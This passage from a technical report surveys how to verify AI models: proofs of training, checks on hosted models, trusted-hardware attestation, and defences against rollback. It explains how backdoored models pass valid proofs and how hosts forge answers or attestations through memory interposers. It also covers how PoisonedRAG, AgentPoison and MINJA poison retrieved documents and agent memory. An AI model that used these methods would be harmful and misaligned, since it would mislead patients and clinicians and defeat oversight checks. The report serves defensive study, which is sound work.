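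Tan and colleagues also prove a property of the finished model, but they calculate it from the committed training data. They repeatedly nudge the weights in directions that increase the error and measure how much the model's sensitivity to these nudges fluctuates. Large fluctuations suggest that the model will do badly on new data. In their tests, this measure flagged backdoored models that test accuracy had missed. The proof took 89 minutes for VGG-11, compared with an estimated 13.5 years to prove every step. But they acknowledge that some backdoors may not affect a model's behaviour on its training data, so no test of this kind is guaranteed to find them.

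In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) aim to prove that a language model's answer comes from a model trained on an authorised dataset. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of the dataset that includes its Merkle root. The provider fine-tunes a model and commits to the difference between the new and the original weights. It then proves that the signature is valid, and that it correctly calculated the difference and multiplied it by certain pseudorandom numbers.

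None of these statements involves training. Suppose the provider changed a weight from 5 in the original model to 8 by training on forbidden data. If the pseudorandom number is 7, the provider can prove that 8 − 5 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21, and attach the hospital's genuine signature for a dataset it never used. Equations like these would hold for any other weights too. In the formal soundness test, a proof counts as a forgery only if the provider uses a description that the authority never signed, so the test doesn't cover this attack.

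ZKPROV also doesn't prove that the committed weights produced the answer. It only hashes the answer with the user's question, which prevents someone from reusing the proof for another question. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining their system with Kaizen and with a proof of the model's answers. That would fill both gaps but bring back the computation that ZKPROV avoids.

The table compares the systems. The figures for Garg and colleagues and for Kaizen come from Liang and colleagues, and the tests used different hardware.

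| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | 10 minutes, plus about an hour to commit | 350 MB | 30 seconds | Committed data and a stated algorithm produced the model |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10.1 million weights | 14.7 minutes per step | 1.63 MB | 0.13 seconds | The same, including every training step |
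| ZKBoost, by Melissaris and colleagues | 100 decision trees | 19 to 53 minutes on a fast network | None to pass on; 52 to 154 GB exchanged | The verifier takes part throughout | Committed data produced the committed trees |
| Akgül and colleagues | Language model with LoRA | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step | 4 to 6 MB | Under 0.2 seconds | Committed data and stated fine-tuning produced the model (claimed) |
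| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds, plus 138 to 206 to commit | 17 to 20 MiB | Under 0.5 seconds | The model gets a stated score on the auditor's text |
| ZKPROV, by Namazi and colleagues | Fine-tuned language model, 8 billion weights | 0.8 to 1.5 seconds in one table, 122 in another | Not reported | 0.4 to 1.5 seconds | An authority signed a dataset description, and the arithmetic on weight changes is correct |

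The systems reported to handle language models in seconds therefore either prove much less than Kaizen does or rest on figures that need confirmation. The most practical choice for the four hospitals may be to train decision trees on their tabular records and prove how the trees were trained. They could also train inside trusted hardware, which is faster but requires trusting the manufacturer.

### A valid proof over poisoned data

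Suppose the dataset includes the bribed doctor's 300 poisoned notes. The developer can commit to this dataset, agree on a seed with the hospitals, train exactly as promised and produce a valid proof of every step, but the model may still have a backdoor.

A dishonest developer can also write the poisoned documents itself, commit to them and train honestly, without bribing anyone. Tan and colleagues assume that the dataset is authentic, so their threat model excludes attacks in which the provider freely chooses or forges it. They add that earlier research on proof of training makes the same assumption. The assumption is reasonable if signatures or oracles establish where the data came from, but checking the origin would not catch the bribed doctor's notes, which are authentic hospital records.

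Developers can also prove facts about the training data. Melissaris and colleagues suggest combining a proof of training with proofs that all the data came from approved sources, or that the developer left out protected content. The same method could show that the developer ran a particular poisoning filter on every record. The doctor's notes would pass the check for approved sources and might well pass the filter too.

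A proof can still help trace the source of the backdoor after someone discovers it. Without one, the doctor could have planted it in the data, the developer could have edited the weights, or the company that rented out the computers could have interfered with the training, and each could blame the others. A complete proof rules out edited weights and altered training steps. If the seed and code were sound and the starting weights were random, the data must be responsible. The commitment prevents the developer from giving investigators a cleaned-up copy of that data.

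Investigators can then search the committed records for the trigger or retrain the model without some of those records. If one of 100 suppliers planted the backdoor, and that supplier's data are enough to plant it on their own, investigators could identify the supplier in about seven training runs by halving the group of suspects each time. This would take little compute for decision trees but a great deal for a large language model.

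The search is possible only if the data still exist, because nobody can recover a dataset from its commitment. The hospitals would therefore need a contract requiring the developer to keep the data as long as the model is in use, and to accept responsibility if it can't produce them.

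## Verifying the model in use, and trusted hardware

A proof of training concerns one file of weights, but the doctors who use the diagnostic model never see that file. They send a patient's notes to a host and get an answer back. The host might be running the promised model, a cheaper one, or a copy someone has altered.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a service that advertises a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights but answers with the 8-billion version. The smaller model needs roughly a ninth of the computation, so the host has an obvious reason to swap them, though it could also do so by mistake.

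### What the answers reveal

The simplest test is to ask the model questions and study the replies. The replies are hard to interpret because they also differ between honest hosts, which may add their own default instructions or use different temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. A dishonest host can also cheat on only some requests.

*API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual replies that would be unusual for the promised model at any temperature. When hosts swapped the model for 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. Competing tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings, detected nothing in 200 requests. *API-TAIL* had a false alarm rate of up to 6.9% on honest services, so an auditor who tested 100 honest hosts might wrongly accuse about seven.

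*AgentProv* (2026) puts the model in situations where it must choose a tool, then compares its choices, rather than its wording, with those of a trusted copy. The method told the models apart in all 630 pairs tested.

Both methods detect a model that behaves differently from the real one. A backdoored copy of the real model would behave almost identically until someone used the trigger, so it would probably pass. A host that recognised the test questions could also pass by sending them to the real model.

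### Proofs of single answers

A host can instead prove that a committed set of weights produced each answer from the given input, with the kind of zero-knowledge proof that developers use for training.

The proofs are slow to produce. According to *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024), zkLLM takes roughly 15 minutes to prove one run of LLaMA-2 13B on 2,048 tokens, while the model alone takes less than a tenth of a second per token. The later zkGPT proves a run of GPT-2 in about 25 seconds, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and its smallest version has only 124 million weights. In 2025, the company Lagrange announced that its own system, DeepProve, had also proved complete GPT-2 runs.

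The hospitals could save time by demanding proofs for a random sample of answers, provided the host had committed to every answer beforehand. If the host swaps the model for 10% of answers, 50 random proofs will catch it 99.5% of the time. Those proofs take 12.5 hours at 15 minutes each. But a host that alters only one diagnosis in 10,000 will almost certainly go undetected.

A valid proof can also be nearly worthless. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that the proof shows only that some private weights give this output in the stated architecture. The host can choose weights that make the computation trivial. In a typical language model, for example, each layer adds its result to its input, so a layer full of zeros changes nothing. A host could fill 28 of 32 layers with zeros and still produce a valid proof that it had run a 32-layer model.

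To prevent this, the user needs to know which weights the commitment represents. Anyone can compute the right commitment for an openly published model. For a secret model, the user can check only that the host keeps using the same weights, unless the developer also proves something about the quality of those weights, as in Liang and colleagues' system.

### Checking a sample of activations

*TOPLOC* (2025) gives up the cryptographic guarantee in return for a check that adds very little work for the host:

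1. While the model writes, the host looks at the activations of the last layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 of them per token, which would take 8,192 bytes to store.
2. Once every 32 tokens, the host keeps only the 128 largest values and packs them into 128 coefficients. At two bytes each, this comes to 8 bytes per token, about a thousandth of the full amount.
3. A verifier with the same weights runs the model over the prompt and the finished answer, then compares its own largest activations with the host's. It allows for small rounding differences between chips.

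The verifier's run is faster than the original because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but must generate them one by one. In *TOPLOC*'s tests, the check detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

These tests mostly concern a host that wants to save money. A host that runs the 8-billion-parameter model instead of the 70-billion one can't know the larger model's activations without running it. *NanoZK* (2026), which proposes proving a model's run layer by layer, distinguishes this kind of cheating (model substitution) from computation forgery, where the answer does not come from the advertised computation at all.

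Forgery is much harder to catch with activations. Suppose the host wants the doctor to read "no treatment needed". It can write that answer by hand, run the promised model once over the notes and the false answer, and commit to the activations. The verifier repeats the run and gets the same numbers. The match shows that the promised model processed this text, but not that it generated it. A host trying to save money gains little this way, since it still has to run the large model, but the expense would not deter an attacker who wants to change a diagnosis.

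The verifier can also check how likely the model was to choose each word. If the model gave "no" a probability of 0.1% at the decisive point, the answer is suspicious, though a model that samples its words at random from these probabilities will occasionally choose unlikely ones. Agreeing on the random numbers beforehand would let the verifier repeat each choice, except in borderline cases that depend on rounding. The verifier needs the weights for all of this, because if only the host has them, it can invent every activation without anyone being able to contradict it.

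### Trusted hardware from start-up to key release

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading or changing what runs there. Modern server versions protect a whole virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software with its own operating system. On Intel's version, TDX, attestation works roughly as follows, according to Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*:

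1. The host starts the virtual machine, and the processor hashes its initial contents. The result is the launch measurement. Hashes of software that loads later go into further registers.
2. The user sends a fresh random number. The virtual machine creates a key pair and puts a hash of the random number and its public key into its report.
3. A special Intel program on the same processor signs the report. A second Intel program vouches for the signing key, and a certificate from Intel vouches for the second program's key.
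4. The user checks the signatures and the random number, and compares the measurements with those of the expected software.
5. If everything matches, the user encrypts the patient's notes for the virtual machine's public key. A developer can release the key to secret weights in the same way.

The measurement covers the server software, so the software has to check the model. If it contains the hash of the right weights and loads only weights that match it, the attestation also identifies the model. Otherwise, the user knows only that genuine server software is running some model.

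Most large models run on graphics chips, and Nvidia's H100 and later chips have a protected mode. The chip uses a signing key installed at the factory to sign a report on its firmware and settings. The virtual machine on the main processor checks the report, agrees on a session key with the chip and encrypts everything that passes between them.

Running a model this way slows it only slightly. Chrapek and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 models on protected Intel processors and found that throughput fell by less than 10% and delay rose by less than 20%. On Nvidia's H100 graphics chips, throughput fell by 4% to 8%, and the loss shrank as workloads grew. Protection slows training on several chips much more, because the chips constantly exchange gradients and have to encrypt each transfer. Lee and colleagues (2025) found that a training step on four protected graphics chips took eight times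 as long on average as on unprotected ones, and up to 41.6 times as long for some models. Nvidia advertises almost no slowdown on its newer Blackwell chips, but independent tests would have to confirm this for training.

| Check | What a pass shows | What the user relies on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this answer | The cryptography, and knowing which weights the commitment stands for | 25 seconds for GPT-2, 15 minutes for a 13-billion model |
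| Committed activations | The promised model gives these activations on this text | A verifier that has the weights | 8 bytes per token and a second, faster run |
| Attestation | A genuine chip started the expected software | The chip's maker and everyone who can touch the machine | Under 10% of throughput, but far more for training on several chips |

Of the three methods, only attestation is already practical for every question a large model answers. It also hides the patient's notes from the host. Whether it can be trusted depends on who has physical control of the machine.

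### Attacks through the memory slots

Protected data has to travel from the processor to the memory modules, so the processor encrypts it first. In 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks on this connection that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. All three also assume that the attacker controls the machine's ordinary software, as an operator already does.

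If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, it produces the same encrypted text both times. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this weakness as a major cause of these attacks. An earlier design for consumer chips produced different encrypted text at every write. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that makers changed this when they moved to server chips, because they wanted to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

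Their attack uses the repetition to steal a key. When Intel's software signs something, it works through a secret number a few bits at a time, looking up a table entry each time. The attacker records the encrypted form of every entry and then watches which one the processor reads. With a table of 16 entries, each lookup would reveal four bits, so 64 lookups would reveal a 256-bit number. One signature was enough to recover the key, which the attackers could then use to sign attestations for machines that had no protection.

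| Attack | Type of memory | Equipment | What the attackers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4, the older type | About $1,000 | Attestation key for Intel SGX, within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Power to read and change memory that SGX protected; also affects AMD's SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5, the current type | Under $1,000 | Key for forging SGX and TDX attestations; signing keys from an AMD-protected machine |
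| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Forged TDX launch measurement; other customers' data in TDX's default mode |

SGX, Intel's older system, protects single programs, and SEV-SNP is AMD's counterpart to TDX. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, while Battering RAM alters it. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Battering RAM's creators as saying that their device behaves normally until they flip a switch, when it redirects protected addresses.

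Chuang and colleagues also got past Nvidia's protection without breaking Nvidia's chip. They forged a TDX report to make the main processor look trustworthy, then took a genuine attestation from a graphics chip in a different computer and presented it as their own. The software passed both checks while the AI workload ran without protection.

The newest attack is the most worrying for AI hosting. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device that stops new data from being written to memory. The device corrupts the write command so that the memory module discards it, then blocks the module's error signal. The old data stay in place and still decrypt correctly, because the encryption doesn't check that the data are up to date.

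With this device, the attackers overwrote the launch measurement of a virtual machine they had started themselves. A dishonest host could therefore start a backdoored server for the diagnostic model, replace its measurement with that of the approved server, and get an attestation with a genuine signature from the processor. Intel's optional stronger mode would not prevent this, but it would prevent another attack, in which each attempt had a 50% chance of switching a customer's machine into debug mode, letting the host copy its memory. The host needs physical access only once, briefly, to install the device, and can do the rest in software. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD as more limited.

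Some attacks don't require physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which uses only the motherboard's firmware. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it succeeded every time and could forge attestations on AMD's current server chips. AMD issued firmware updates. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on an earlier AMD generation, Milan, that extracts the secret seed behind a chip's attestation keys, which makes any later statement that the chip has been updated hard to believe.

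Even a genuine attestation can describe a different machine from the one that receives the user's data. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar examined seven methods of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None stopped a relay attack in which the user checks a sound server but sends the data to a malicious one. The affected products include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

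### How makers and networks responded

Intel says its memory encryption is not meant to stop interposers, and it did not plan to issue a formal vulnerability notice for WireTap or Battering RAM. It kept that position after TEE.fail. AMD also treats such attacks as out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can repair the encryption in existing processors, so they will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

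The researchers demonstrated their attacks on systems from several blockchain networks. The Hacker News (2025) lists Phala, Secret, Crust and IntegriTEE as exposed to WireTap. An engineer at Ritual, a company that uses this hardware, wrote *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, which reports that the WireTap team joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation and received the network's master secret. TEE.fail also affected Secret, as well as Phala's dstack software and BuilderNet, which assembles blocks for Ethereum.

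The damage to Secret was especially large because all its validators share one master key, which *TEE.fail* extracted by attacking a single node. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* had warned in 2022 that a leak of this key would reveal every private transaction since the chain began.

On 30 September, Phala (2025) responded to WireTap by abandoning SGX for TDX and Nvidia's protected mode. Four weeks later, TEE.fail broke TDX as well. Phala (2025) then said that its customers remained safe because its servers were in guarded data centres, but conceded that attestation does not show where a workload runs. Secret Network gave a similar answer. Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had attacked only a laboratory copy and that its real operators need approval and must use vetted cloud companies.

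These replies are reasonable, and no evidence here shows that criminals have used an interposer. But they all require trusting a building and its staff instead of the chip. The hardware's advertised purpose was to protect data even from the cloud company.

The networks are now trying to add evidence of where their machines are. Secret, Phala and others formed an alliance called Proof of Cloud, whose members inspect one another's machines. According to zkVerify (2025), they attested five machines at two hosting companies in the first ceremony, which shows how slowly the method grows. Flashbots describes a simpler approach from Google, a public registry where anyone can look up the identifier in a TDX attestation to see whether the processor belongs to Google. Rezabek and colleagues propose having a second security chip, certified by the cloud company, sign for the same machine. Their scheme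 assumes that a cloud company would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its customers.

### When the host may be the attacker

A decentralised network is usually meant to let anyone with a suitable machine join. This is the worst case for trusted hardware, because the operator owns the machine and can open it at any time without having to get past guards. With $159 in parts and some skill, the operator could pass attestation while serving an altered model and reading the patients' notes. A clinic that rents a protected machine from a large cloud company is much safer, because an outsider would need an accomplice inside the company. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

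Using more hosts makes false answers easier to detect but private data more likely to leak. Suppose ten hosts run the same model on the same question about a patient's notes, and each has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest. A false answer will go unnoticed only if all ten are dishonest and give the same one, which has a chance of at most about one in ten trillion. But each host has a copy of the notes, and the chance that at least one is dishonest is 40%. Splitting the notes cryptographically among the hosts would prevent any one of them from reading the notes, but would make the computation much slower. Comparing answers also works only if honest hosts get matching results despite rounding and no one person owns several of the ten.

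Ordinary computers do not solve the problem either. Darkbloom, a project of Eigen Labs, runs AI models on people's Macs. The Ritual engineer notes that Darkbloom relies on the operating system's protections to keep the Macs' owners out, without hardware encryption of the memory, and that Eigen Labs controls the central coordinator.

### Documents and memories that arrive during use

Even if the host is honest and its hardware is sound, an attacker can poison the medical articles that the diagnostic model may look up for each question, or the notes it may keep from earlier conversations.

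Zou and colleagues tested poisoned documents in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then writes short texts supporting that answer. Each text can begin with the question, so the search software ranks it as highly relevant. With five such texts per question in a collection of millions, the models gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. This is far easier than poisoning training, because the five texts compete only with the few other documents that match the question. Zou and colleagues found the defences they tried insufficient.

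Agents that store past tasks and reuse them as examples have a similar weakness. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen and colleagues poisoned less than 0.1% of an agent's memory or document collection and succeeded more than 80% of the time when a request contained their trigger. MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues (2025), works even when the attacker can't edit the memory directly. The attacker asks ordinary-looking questions that lead the agent to write misleading notes itself, for instance that one patient's records are under another patient's number, so later users get the wrong patient's data. More than 95% of attempts to plant a note succeeded, and the planted notes misled the agent in over 70% of cases on most test sets. The attack works only if users share a memory.

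Trusted hardware would stop a host from changing these notes in protected memory, as long as the hardware itself is not compromised. Like signatures and oracles, it can't detect malicious text from an approved source. In MINJA, the agent wrote the false note itself, so the agent's signature on it would be valid.

More useful protections control how the software uses the text. The software can keep each user's memory separate, record which conversation produced each note, and require a doctor's approval before a note affects other patients. It can also prevent text in a retrieved article from triggering an action, such as changing a prescription. These rules are ordinary software, and attestation can show that the host is running them.

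### Going back to an earlier state

A host can also cause harm by restoring old data, which is called a rollback attack. Suppose the agent's memory contains the false penicillin entry on Monday and a doctor corrects it on Tuesday. The host can then shut the machine down and restore Monday's encrypted copy, which decrypts properly because the protected software wrote it. A rollback can also bring back a cancelled permission or a model that the developer has withdrawn.

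Personal computers face the same problem with PINs. A laptop that limits wrong guesses has to store the number made so far, and a thief who can restore an earlier copy of that storage gets more guesses. Makers therefore use a counter that can only go up, kept in a flash memory chip, and the computer rejects any stored state that doesn't match it. *Hello Again* (2026) describes how attackers can defeat such counters. One flaw leaks the secret key that a Winbond chip uses to authenticate its counter. Another, in how AMD's systems use these chips, lets attackers defeat the counter even if the chip itself has no flaw.

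A shared ledger can replace the counter with one that the host doesn't own:

1. After every change, the protected software encrypts and saves its state, then posts the state's hash and a number one higher than the last to the ledger.
2. When it restarts, it reads the latest entry and refuses any saved state with a different hash.
3. The host carries all the machine's network traffic and could show it an old copy of the ledger. The software therefore posts a fresh random number and waits until the ledger's computers have signed an entry containing it.

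If the host restores Monday's memory, the hash won't match Tuesday's entry. The ledger also exposes a host that starts two copies of the agent from the same state and shows them to different doctors, because only one copy can post the next number. As with the access log, the hospitals could countersign the entries instead of using a blockchain. A rollback would then go unnoticed only if enough hospitals helped the host.

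The software has to wait for the ledger after each change, so this works better for daily updates than for every line of a conversation. If the machine fails between saving a change and posting to the ledger, the software needs a safe way to finish the update, or it will treat the crash as an attack. The ledger also can't restore memory that the host has deleted, so someone other than the host needs to keep a copy.

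The ledger works only if the protected software hashes the right data. DDRop also returns memory to an earlier state, but it does so while the machine is running. If the device drops a correction before the software computes the hash, the software may post the hash of the uncorrected memory to the ledger, and that memory will then match at every later check.
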